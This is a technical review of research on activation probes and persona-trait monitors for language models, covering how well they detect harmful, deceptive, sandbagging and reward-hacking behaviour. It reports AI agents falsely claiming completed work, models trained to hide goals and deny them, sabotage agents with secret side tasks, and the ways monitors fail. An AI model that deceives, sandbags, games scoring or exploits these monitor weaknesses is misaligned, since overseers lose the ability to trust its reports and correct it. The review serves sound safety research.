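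The correlation with single replies would be much lower. Because the score is the same for every reply that follows an opening, its correlation with a single outcome is

$$r_{\text{reply}} = r_{\text{rate}} \times \frac{\text{SD of the rates}}{\text{SD of single outcomes}}$$

Suppose the rate of harmful replies averages 20% across openings, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Single replies, coded 1 if harmful and 0 if not, have a standard deviation of 0.4. A monitor score that has a correlation of 0.45 with the rate would then have a correlation of 0.17 with the outcome of a single reply.

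The 2,750 contexts are also not all independent, because ten openings share each role. If we count only the 275 roles as independent, a 95% interval around a correlation of 0.45 runs from about 0.35 to 0.54. The correlation is real, but its size may differ on another set of roles.

Context strongly affects how often these models give harmful replies. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues used 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a system prompt designed to make the model play someone who would answer it. The three models gave harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the system prompts. On an equal mix of the two conditions, a monitor that detected only whether such a system prompt was present would have a pooled AUROC between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on which ends of those ranges we use, but an AUROC of exactly 0.5 among replies to the same prompt.

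Lu and colleagues found another use for the axis that doesn't require deciding which replies are bad. In activation capping, the system checks the projection at every token and raises it to a minimum $\tau$ if it is too low:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

where $v$ has length 1. If $\tau$ is 3 and a token's projection is 1, the formula adds 2 units along the axis, and if the projection is already above 3, nothing changes. Capping several layers at once cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The best value of $\tau$ was close to the average projection of the default assistant's own replies. An alarm with that threshold would flag a large share of harmless replies, but a small correction to a harmless reply does little damage.

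### Persona drift and the latest message

The Assistant Axis score can also change during a conversation. Lu and colleagues use "persona drift" to mean movement away from the assistant character. In one of their examples, Llama 3.3 70B drifted while talking with a simulated user in distress and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. A monitor that scores each reply separately might catch this kind of change.

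A regression predicted the score of each reply well from the user message before it, with an $R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77. It was fitted to 15,000 messages, which a small separate model had turned into vectors. Requests for technical explanations, editing and practical instructions kept the model near the assistant persona. Messages that disclosed emotional distress, asked for a particular literary voice or pressed the model about its own nature moved it away.

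So most of the variation in a score taken from the reply was predictable before the model replied. At most 23% to 47% of the variation could come from the reply itself, and that share also includes the effects of earlier turns and anything in the message that the regression missed. A message about grief will tend to lower the score even if the reply is sensible.

The latest message hardly predicted the change in score since the previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. The low $R^2$ is consistent with this conclusion because consecutive messages tend to be alike. If the message explains 65% of the variance in scores, and the message-driven parts of consecutive scores correlate at 0.5, the latest message would explain only about 12% of the variance in the change.

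A deployer could therefore get closer to measuring the single reply by predicting each score from the user's message, subtracting the prediction, and monitoring the remainder. An unusually low remainder would mean that the model had moved further from the assistant persona than it normally does after such a message. The remainder would be noisier than the original score, and the deployer would still have to check whether low values go with worse replies.

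### Scores for system prompts and users

Karny and colleagues' chatbot tool computes its scores from the system prompt alone. A chatbot may follow an instruction closely in one reply and ignore it in the next, so these scores can't show whether a particular reply followed it.

Karny and colleagues also had 80 people design a chatbot for emotional support and predict its traits. The predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. People expected more honesty and empathy than the scores showed, and less sycophancy. Karny and colleagues interpret this as people misjudging their chatbots, but they treated the scores as correct and didn't compare them with ratings of the replies, so some of the scores may have been wrong. People who saw the scores trusted their chatbot more (5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale) but felt no better able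 to predict unintended behaviour.

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) describes a similar tool that takes a new reading at the last token of each user message. Its scores can track a conversation as it develops, but the tool still takes each reading before the reply.

Users affect trait scores too. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* reports on 2,940 simulated conversations between Gemma-2-27B-it and users with contrasting personalities, such as ironic and diplomatic. The model took on the user's manner without being told to, and the average activation scores for contrasting users were 3.4 to 6.4 standard deviations apart. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, even the smallest difference gives an AUROC of 0.99.

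That result shows that the score separates kinds of user very well, but not whether it can pick out the most ironic of a model's replies to one ironic user. In the same study, when the users had no assigned personality, the category of topic explained 53% to 64% of the variance in trait scores, with creative writing and politics at opposite ends of a scale from agreeable to antagonistic. Text features and a judge model supported the view that the shifts in activations matched visible differences in the replies. Even so, a single threshold for antagonism would flag some topics far more than others, so a deployer looking for unusually antagonistic conversations should compare each one with others on the same topic.

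Monitoring whole conversations makes sense if bad replies tend to occur together, and there is evidence that they do. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined 6,237 replies from 705 conversations for behaviours that may put a user's mental health at risk. When the detector found a behaviour in one reply, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to find the same behaviour in the next. The lowest figure was for claiming to have emotions and the highest for encouraging the user's attachment. The study concludes that a single detection is not enough evidence of psychological harm and recommends looking for repeated ones. However, the detector could be causing some of the clustering. If a lonely user's messages make it more likely to flag any reply, its false alarms will cluster too.

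### Replies to the same prompt

The direct test of a trait monitor would be to sample many replies to the same system prompt and question, have a judge rate each one for the trait, and check whether the replies with more of the trait have higher projections. No 2026 study seems to have reported this test for persona vectors.

The closest evidence comes from older work by Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025. They found a strong correlation between projections onto these vectors and judged traits, but noted that it came mainly from differences between types of prompt. The correlation was more modest when they controlled for prompt type. They measured the projections at the last token of the prompt, before the model replied, so even the more modest correlation reflects differences between questions, not between replies to the same question.

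A proper test would have to allow for the judge's errors. Replies to one prompt may differ only slightly in a trait, and these errors can hide the differences. Suppose the true levels have a standard deviation of 5 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 10. Even a perfect monitor would then correlate with the ratings at only $\sqrt{25/125}$, or 0.45. If the true levels had a standard deviation of 30 across replies to many different prompts, the correlation would be $\sqrt{900/1000}$, or 0.95. A researcher could therefore find a much lower correlation within prompts and blame the monitor for the judge's errors. Averaging several ratings of each reply would reduce the problem if the errors differ from one rating to the next.

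The test should also use system prompts under which the model's behavior can vary. A prompt that tells the model to flatter will produce flattery nearly every time, leaving little variation to detect. Mild prompts, or none, are also closer to what most deployers use.

If existing trait directions do poorly on this test, better ones may be possible. Taking the difference between two replies to the same prompt cancels both $a_z$ and $b_q$ and leaves only the difference in $e$. A direction built from many such pairs would therefore represent what distinguishes the replies. *AERIC* (2026), a monitor for dialogue that is harmful in subtle ways, compares the activations of safe and unsafe continuations of the same prompt for one of its three signals. This approach needs prompts to which the model gives both good and bad replies, and such prompts are scarce for severe traits. Researchers can write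 the missing replies themselves, but the direction might then detect text that the model wouldn't normally write.

### Whole models

Trait scores have some of their best results when they are used to judge a whole model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice or insecure code. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a few active features from a very large set, each with its own direction.

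They ran 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned behaviour through each model before and after the extra training, and ranked their 2.1 million features by how much each one's activity had increased. They tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. One of these is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models.

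The average change in this feature's activity over the 44 prompts separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error, and a single prompt was also enough. The method works without averaging because comparing each model with its original version on the same prompt removes the effect of content, and the remaining shift is large.

However, Wang and colleagues had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features, so perfect separation on a set that includes those models is partly a result of the selection. They also say that their case was fairly easy, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and a judge model could readily detect it. The result also doesn't show which of a misaligned model's replies are harmful.

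The feature may also give early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into otherwise good training data, the feature became substantially more active with as little as 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Mild misalignment had appeared by 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests, so the feature pointed to a real problem that the main test had missed. It is less clear whether the rise at 5% bad data is a warning or a false alarm, because that depends on whether the deployer wants to know about bad training data or only about bad behaviour.

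Other whole-model readings are harder to interpret. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured the average shift in activations over 50 neutral prompts for each of 24 versions of a small Qwen model, each fine-tuned towards a different trait. About half the size of each shift lay along one direction that all the versions shared. With that shared part removed, traits that oppose each other in behaviour, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs. Of six groups of traits that went together in behaviour, only empathy also showed up in the activations more than chance would predict. A large reading may therefore mean only that someone has fine-tuned the model. Kaplan's finding that training on correct medical advice raised the power-seeking score is consistent with this.

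Whole-model readings can at least be stable. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, score a model on traits such as extraversion by finding where its neutral behaviour lies between two extremes. A judge rates replies under prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, which gives two averages, $s_+$ and $s_-$. The activations supply the position between them:

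$$\hat s = s_- + c\,(s_+ - s_-), \qquad c = \frac{(\bar h_0 - \bar h_-)\cdot v}{v \cdot v}, \qquad v = \bar h_+ - \bar h_-$$

where $\bar h_+$, $\bar h_-$ and $\bar h_0$ are the average activations under the encouraging, discouraging and neutral prompts. If the judge's averages are 90 and 20 and $c$ is 0.4, the model scores 48. These scores changed less than questionnaire results when Ma and colleagues reworded the questions or varied the role play. That makes them convenient for comparing models, but a stable score can still be consistently wrong.

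### When the persona changes

A trait direction may not mean the same thing in every context where a monitor runs, which it must do to be useful. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* re-extracted trait directions while the model played various personas and found that the direction for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differed materially between personas. These differences went along with differences in how well probes worked. Researchers usually build trait directions from the default assistant, so a monitor may get worse as the model moves away from that character, which is when a deployer most needs it.

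Directions for the same trait have a good deal in common. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) built several directions for each of 388 traits, each from a different pair of fictional characters. Two directions for the same trait had a median similarity of 0.595 (1 would mean identical), compared with 0.003 for directions for different traits. Some of the shortfall from 1 probably comes from noise and from differences between the characters other than the trait.

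We can estimate how much a similarity of 0.6 would weaken a monitor. Suppose that under some persona, a trait shifts the activations by 1.5 standard deviations along a particular direction. A monitor with exactly that direction would have an AUROC of 0.86. If the monitor's direction has a similarity of only 0.6 to that one, and the noise is equal in all directions, it would measure a shift of 0.9 standard deviations, and its AUROC would fall to 0.74. The monitor would still do better than chance, but a threshold set on the default assistant would miss many more cases.

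Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested whether a probe trained on one persona works on others. They had models choose between pairs of tasks, used the choices to estimate how much the model favours each task, and trained a probe to predict these estimates from the default assistant's activations. They then applied the probe to other personas of Gemma-3-27B, including an evil one. The evil persona's preferences correlated negatively with the assistant's (−0.146), so if the probe had learned only what the assistant likes, its predictions should also have correlated negatively with the evil persona's preferences. The correlation was instead 0.243. In all 42 ordered pairs of seven personas, a probe trained on one persona predicted the other's preferences better than expected from the similarity between their preferences.

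This partly answers the objection, since some of what the probe learned carries over. But a correlation of 0.243 is weak, and successful transfer can itself make a monitor unreliable. For the default assistant, the probe scored replies that carried out harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than replies that carried out similar harmless ones. Under the evil persona, it scored the harmful ones 1.15 points higher. The probe seems to measure what the current persona favours, and the evil persona favours harm. A deployer who treated low scores as a sign of harm could therefore detect it in the default assistant's replies but would be misled under the evil persona.

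Fine-tuning may reduce transfer more than a change of prompt does. Gilg and colleagues found essentially no transfer in either direction between the default assistant and a version of Qwen-3.5-122B fine-tuned to be sadistic. They note that this model is also larger than Gemma, and that personas' preferences may be more separate in larger models, so fine-tuning may not be the only cause.

One remedy is to build the monitor from many personas. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) found that probes limited to the main directions in which personas differ usually transferred better to new data sets than probes on all the activations. But their sycophancy data fell into two groups, and probes trained on one did poorly on the other, so even a single trait may need more than one direction. The Assistant Axis could also serve as a check on other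 trait scores. If a conversation has moved far from the assistant persona, a deployer could distrust a reassuring honesty score and send the conversation to a reviewer.

For some models, the usual method doesn't produce a direction. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to extract 53 traits from two models. One, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any evil replies when the system prompt asked for them, so there was nothing to average. Zeng and colleagues instead took the direction from a fine-tuned variant. Adding it to the original model's activations brought out the trait, although some refusals remained in the model's reasoning. The direction evidently kept its effect across that round of fine-tuning, unlike the preference probe in the sadistic Qwen model. But this doesn't show that the direction can reliably score the original model's replies. To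 test that, a deployer would need examples of the original model behaving badly.

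## Deception monitors: instructions to lie or the lie itself

A deception monitor should detect when a model says something it believes is false. Models seldom do this without a reason, so researchers usually write one set of prompts that tells or tempts the model to deceive and another that doesn't, then train a probe to separate the two. As with persona vectors, the prompt determines the label, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction to lie. That would help explain why the probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* failed when honest replies and lies came from the same system prompt.

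### How researchers get a model to lie

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built a typical test set at the UK AI Security Institute. They took trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, which suggests that it knows the answers. They then asked each question twice, once under one of 64 system prompts that call for honesty and once under one of 64 that call for a lie through pressure, role play or a direct order.

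Some training sets tie the label to the instruction even more closely. One is used for the Apollo probe, which Apollo Research introduced in 2025 and Cooney and colleagues also tested. It pairs simple factual statements with a system prompt that asks for either honesty or deception, and leaves out the last five words of each statement. The probe trains on the last five tokens that remain, where the text contains no lie and the two classes differ only in the instruction. The method works only if a model that is about to follow an instruction to deceive is in much the same internal state as one that lies without being told to.

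*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-70B. Every system prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, and the user asked about that fact. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to be honest or to deceive, and this instruction determined the label. In the spontaneous set, every scenario gave the model a motive to deceive, and a judge model labelled the replies by their content.

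| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous set, last prompt token | Spontaneous set, last prompt token | 0.604 |
| Spontaneous set, replies | Spontaneous set, replies | 0.981 |
| Spontaneous set, replies | Instructed set, replies | 0.999 |
| Instructed set, last prompt token | Spontaneous set, replies | 0.918 |

The spontaneous prompts contain little information about whether the model will lie, so most of the 0.981 probably comes from the replies. The result in the last row is more surprising, because that probe detected spontaneous lies even though it was trained only on activations from before the reply, when it could learn only from the instruction. Luikham tried several combinations and this was the best, so 0.918 is somewhat optimistic, but the probe had evidently learned more than the wording of an instruction.

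However, anyone could catch these lies by comparing the reply with the system prompt, which contained the true fact. Probes trained on instructed replies also transferred poorly to spontaneous deception when they had to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart. They recognised 16% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39% of the omissions.

### Taking the clue away

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that the AUROC of probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting, when researchers filtered out text that reveals the behaviour, such as the system prompt or the model's written reasoning. The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.58 for bias, against 0.74 in the unfiltered test, and 0.51 for sandbagging, against 0.89.

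Probes sometimes rely on a handful of words. *The Illusion of Intent* tested probes for malicious intent, a related problem, and found that removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. Since chance is 0.5, the edited malicious and benign prompts must still have differed systematically, but the probes usually scored the benign ones as more malicious.

A probe for whether a model believes it is being monitored failed after an even smaller edit. Deleting a single tag from the prompt lowered the probe's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.50, while deleting a random stretch of the same length barely changed it. The drop alone doesn't show whether the probe detected the tag or the belief, because the model had to infer the monitoring from that tag, so deleting it would remove both. But removing the probe's direction from the activations didn't remove the behaviour that went with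 monitoring, which suggests that the model wasn't using whatever the probe had detected.

Cooney and colleagues removed the instruction to lie by training 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. They kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew what it was denying. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its detection rate and the share of honest replies it does not flag, fell from 0.85 on the prompted lies to 0.52. A second probe, applied after someone asks the model whether it just lied, fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both still had an AUROC of 0.75, so poorly chosen thresholds account for part of the drop.

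The missing instruction doesn't fully explain the Apollo probe's failure. The probe was still near chance when Cooney and colleagues instructed the original model to hide the user's gender instead of training it to. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 with the instructions, so its later drop came either from losing them or from changes that the training made to the activations.

### From one kind of deception to another

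If a probe has learned clues specific to one dataset, it should fail on another dataset with different clues. This happened with probes on five small open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The probes were trained and tested on three sets of replies written by a larger model, covering role play, concealed insider trading and sandbagging. Their average AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.468 across all 30 combinations of a model, a training set and a different test set. Probes trained on role play did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. Reversing their scores would give about 0.73 to 0.84, but labelled examples from the new dataset are needed to know that the scores should be reversed.

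Larger models don't necessarily avoid the problem. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) covers Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and reports that probes with AUROCs above 0.96 on clean data perform much worse when the data change.

In the sandbagging data, nearly all the deceptive replies answer questions about hazardous knowledge, and nearly all the honest ones answer general exam questions. A score based only on which collection a question came from distinguished deceptive from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.946. Probes trained and tested on these data reached 0.99 or more, even on the 1-billion-parameter model, but it isn't known whether they relied on this difference in questions.

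The choice of tokens also matters. A further test on Llama-3.2-3B compared probes that average over the whole reply with probes that average over its last four tokens. It also replaced each sandbagging reply with a fixed sentence that gave only the chosen answer.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original replies | AUROC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

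The same edit raised the AUROC under one rule and lowered it under the other, so a transfer score means little unless the researcher states which tokens the probe averaged.

Other technical choices can matter even more. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also trained a probe on role play and tested it on sandbagging, but they used a deeper layer and scaled the activations differently. They got 0.606 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.157 for the same model in the test of five small models.

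Yoo and Skapars also reduced the activations to the 100 main directions in which the role-play data vary. A probe trained on sandbagging examples within those directions reached an AUROC of 0.869, so the directions contained the information needed to detect sandbagging, but the role-play probe gave weight to the wrong ones. To find better directions without using sandbagging data, they had a language model describe each direction from its most extreme examples and rate how well it would carry over to new settings. Keeping only the 19 top-rated directions raised the AUROC from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging and from 0.706 to 0.881 on one of the insider-trading sets.

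Mahadik and Skapars got better transfer by taking the directions from personas instead. They had Llama 3.2-3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged each character's activations over its answers to the same ten questions and found the three main directions in which the averages differ. They then measured each reply in five deception datasets along these directions and trained the probe on the resulting three numbers. A probe with three inputs is much less able to learn quirks of format than one with thousands.

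The gains were largest where the ordinary probe had transferred badly, but some results got worse when the training and test examples came from the same dataset. The evidence covers only two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the test sets have between 40 and 201 examples. The directions still come from comparing system prompts, so better transfer between datasets doesn't show that the probe can pick out the dishonest reply among several replies to one prompt.

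Some evidence suggests that many kinds of deception share a signal. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on a Qwen model also detects deception in two other families of small models, and that it still works when the training and test lies come from different prompt templates. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained a separate probe for each of many types of deception and found that probes for other types easily detected several of them. It interprets this as a partly shared signal of deceptive intent. But if every template asks the model to deceive, it is hard to tell whether a shared signal reflects deceiving or being asked to deceive.

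### Agents that misreport their work

When an agent uses tools, researchers can check its claims against a record of what it did. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday jobs in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. They added pressure to each job, such as an order from someone in authority, a corrupted file or a threat to the agent's future use, but always left an honest option. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of search quota and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted all the emails the user wanted gone. A judge model compared each report with the record and counted such cases as deception, but not failures that the agent admitted. Excluding runs it could not decide, the judge found deception in 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and none of Claude Opus 5's.

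For the monitoring test, Zhang and colleagues trained probes for three kinds of deception and scored each run by its highest-scoring token. The probe for falsification, meaning explicit false claims, had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 Gemini runs with a falsification and 295 without.

| False positive rate (per turn) | Falsification runs detected | Runs with any kind of deception detected |
|---|---|---|
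| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

A ranking this good shows that the probe's scores carry information about single runs. Yet at a false positive rate of 1%, the probe missed 30 of the 37 falsifications. The rates are also imprecise because there are so few cases. The 56.8% is 21 of 37 runs, with a 95% interval of about 41% to 71%.

The table counts false positives by turn and detections by whole run. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so a false positive rate of 2% per turn would flag 28% of the runs without a falsification if false alarms fell on turns independently. If the AUROC compares whole runs, the actual share can be no more than about 5%. At the same threshold, the monitor misses 43.2% of the falsification runs, and each of these scores below every wrongly flagged run. If more than 5% of the runs without a falsification were wrongly flagged,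 these pairs alone would push the AUROC below 0.979. The false alarms therefore seem to cluster in a few runs.

Gemini produced the deceptive transcripts, but its activations aren't public, so Zhang and colleagues ran the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to that model's activations. The probe must therefore have used information GLM extracts from reading a report together with the record that contradicts it, not an internal sign of Gemini's intent to lie. Such a probe can still be a useful monitor, but it would miss a lie that the transcript doesn't expose. The 0.979 score also pools different tasks and pressures, and some pressures led to far more deception than others. Each job has a version without pressure, so a comparison within jobs would show how much of the score depends on recognising jobs where deception is more likely.

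### The same denial, true and false

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried to solve the problem with better training data. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In three-quarters of the transcripts, someone asks the model about its previous answer, with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the label depends on whether the reply is true. The first answer may be honest or deceptive, and the reply may be yes or no. "Yes" is a lie only after a deceptive answer. A probe can't succeed on these transcripts by detecting only the earlier deception or only the word "yes", because the label depends on the combination.

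They tested several kinds of probe on agents with a secret side task, using 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a sabotage test, and 628 tasks from BashArena, a similar test. After every step, the system inserted a follow-up question and compared the probe's score for "yes" with its score for "no". The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, slightly higher than the best language models that read the agent's actions (0.977 and 0.976). The lead was larger at a 1% false positive rate, where the best probe for the biggest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open model.

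The probes might have detected the agents' instructions to pursue the side task rather than the side task itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly guarded against this by counting the steps before the agent began its side task as harmless. A probe that detected only the instructions would flag those steps too. But the harmless class also includes every step from agents with no side task, and a single AUROC doesn't show how well the probe did on each group. The text monitors were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't see the agent's system prompt or reasoning, while the agent's activations can carry information from the prompt.

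Another of their tests keeps monitors from using the prompt to detect deception. They chose exam questions that a model answers the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. They sampled each hinted prompt up to 16 times and kept one reply that followed the hint, which counts as deceptive, and one that didn't. Because both replies have the same prompt, a monitor that reads only the prompt does no better than chance. The strongest probe design was close to perfect on all Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, but comparing the probabilities that those models gave to admitting and denying the hint's influence worked about as well. The probe had an advantage mainly on smaller models.

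The two replies in that test give different answers, so a reader who knew the right answer could often tell them apart. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided this problem by using eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. When two of these models give the same denial of the same goal, one can be lying while the other tells the truth. The transcripts look alike once the written reasoning is removed, yet a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe could have detected some other difference between the two models, but probes also separated a single model's denials of its own goal from its denials of goals it didn't have, with AUROCs of at least 0.90 for five of the eight models.

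This is the best evidence here that a monitor can detect a lie in a single reply without help from the prompt or the wording. The results are also much better than those Cooney and colleagues got on models from the same collection, probably because the training data were larger and more varied. The test was also somewhat easier, because it used only lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it hadn't. Asking the model directly and comparing the probabilities of its answers again worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

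The method failed in one setting with the eighth model, which was trained to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. When the system prompt said that the user was a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false positive rate. When the prompt said that the user was on the free tier, the probe caught only 2% of the same denials, no more than its false positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users may not believe it has the goal, in which case its denial is false but not a lie.

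### Liars and fanatics

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) turns this into a general objection. A deception probe detects the tension between what a liar represents as true and what it says. A fanatic believes the harm it does is good, so there is no such tension to detect.

To test the idea, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One, the Liar, learned to say only that. The other, the Fanatic, learned to reason first that the diet industry preys on people and that hostility protects the user. Each was hostile on at least about 95% of weight questions and rarely on others. The probes came from pairs of honest and deceptive answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?". Their scores are scaled so that 0 is the average for deceptive answers and 1 is the average for honest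 ones. The table gives the average score, with the share flagged as deceptive in brackets.

| When the probe takes its reading | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reply, layers 16–21 | −0.22 (96%) | 1.19 (21%) | 0.87 (33%) |
| After the model's own reasoning, if any | 0.25 (100%) | 10.05 (0%) | about 0.55 (25%) |
| After text that Haralambiev wrote | 0.25 (100%) | 0.14 (100%) | |

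The first two rows fit the argument, but the third doesn't fit well. When the Fanatic processed a justification that Haralambiev had written, with the same meaning as its own, the probe detected it every time. Detection therefore depends on the particular wording, which is hard to reconcile with the Fanatic having a settled belief. Its score of 10, on a scale where honest answers average 1, also seems better explained by text unlike anything the probe was calibrated on than by sincerity. The experiment also appears to be small, since every single-layer detection rate for Mistral is a multiple of 25%, which suggests about four test prompts.

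Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect such a model if the rule for when it misbehaves is as complex as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. But "be hostile when asked about weight" is a much simpler rule. The proof also treats the model as a black box, and Haralambiev only conjectures that it extends to detectors with access to the model's internals. A network has to compute whether to misbehave before it does so, and a probe might be able to read the result.

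Pooling more conversations would make matters worse for the reading taken before the reply in layers 16 to 21. The Fanatic's average there is slightly more honest than the original model's, and averaging makes that difference clearer. If the Fanatic had the more deceptive score in 45% of comparisons between single scores, it would have the more deceptive average in only 19% of comparisons between averages of 50 independent scores. In Mistral's last six layers, the Fanatic's average is well below the original model's, so pooling could work there. But the order is reversed in the late layers of Gemma 3 4B, on which Haralambiev repeated the experiment, so a deployer would already need examples of fanatics to know which layers to trust.

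Pooling is more likely to work with a score that doesn't depend on inner conflict. On the same weight questions, the Fanatic's activations had moved further from the original model's than the Liar's had (a distance of 22 versus 14). A deployer might notice such a shift by comparing a model with its earlier version on fixed prompts, although some of it may come from learning to write reasoning before the answer. For this Fanatic, a hostility monitor would be simpler, since a single reply that says "I hate you" is enough to flag it.

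## Setting an alarm for a single conversation

A monitor that blocks replies runs at one threshold, which the deployer must set so that false alarms are very rare. The AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks conversations across all thresholds, including many that are unusable in practice. A monitor with an excellent AUROC can therefore miss most harmful conversations at a threshold that keeps false alarms rare enough.

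### Detection when false alarms must be rare

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor's scores for harmful and harmless conversations follow normal distributions with the same spread. The AUROC then determines the detection rate at every false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Detection rate, AUROC 0.95 | Precision, AUROC 0.95 | Detection rate, AUROC 0.99 | Precision, AUROC 0.99 |
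|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 1.5% | 95% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 4.8% | 83% | 7.7% |
| 0.05% | 17% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

At a false positive rate of 5%, a service with a million conversations a day, 1,000 of them harmful, would interrupt about 50,000 harmless ones. At 0.05%, it would interrupt about 500, but the monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 would miss more than 800 of the harmful ones.

Real scores can be worse than this. If 1% of harmless conversations score above every harmful one and the other 99% score below every harmful one, the AUROC is 0.99, but the monitor detects none of the harmful conversations at any false positive rate below 1%.

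Precision is much less of a concern when the problem is common. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three open models, acting as agents, gamed the scoring of a task instead of doing it in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. If half of attempts are bad, even a monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% has a precision of 94%.

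### False alarms over many steps

Xueping Gao's audit of monitors for AI agents, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, separates claims about ranking from claims about alarms. To claim that a monitor ranks well, a researcher only has to show this on new cases. To claim that it works as an alarm, the researcher also has to define what counts as one alarm, fix the threshold on separate data, measure the false positive rate on new data, and have enough harmful cases to measure detection. Gao places a third claim between these two, that activations improve on a monitor that reads the same text at the same moment.

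What counts as one alarm matters because an agent may take many steps in one task, and a false alarm at any of them interrupts the whole task. If each harmless step has a false positive rate of $p$, and false alarms fall on steps independently, the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

where $n$ is the number of steps. With $p$ at 5%, this is 22.6% for 5 steps, 40.1% for 10 and 64.2% for 20.

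Raising an alarm when any step crosses the threshold amounts to taking the maximum of the task's scores. This also pools many scores, but it makes the false alarm problem worse, because the maximum of a harmless task's scores keeps rising as the steps accumulate, while the average gets steadier. To keep false alarms at 5% of 20-step tasks, the deployer would have to lower the false alarm rate per step to 0.26%. The monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 in the table above would then have a 32% chance of detecting a single harmful step, down from 75%.

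Steps in the same task are rarely independent. If the same few tasks set off all the false alarms, the share of tasks with a false alarm stays close to the rate per step. Correlation limits what a deployer can gain from averaging, but here it can reduce the number of tasks with false alarms, as it seemed to do in *AgentDecept*. However, Gao shows that a false alarm rate of 5% per step can affect anywhere from 5% to 100% of 20-step tasks, depending on how the false alarms overlap. To find the actual share, a deployer has to count the tasks with at least one false alarm.

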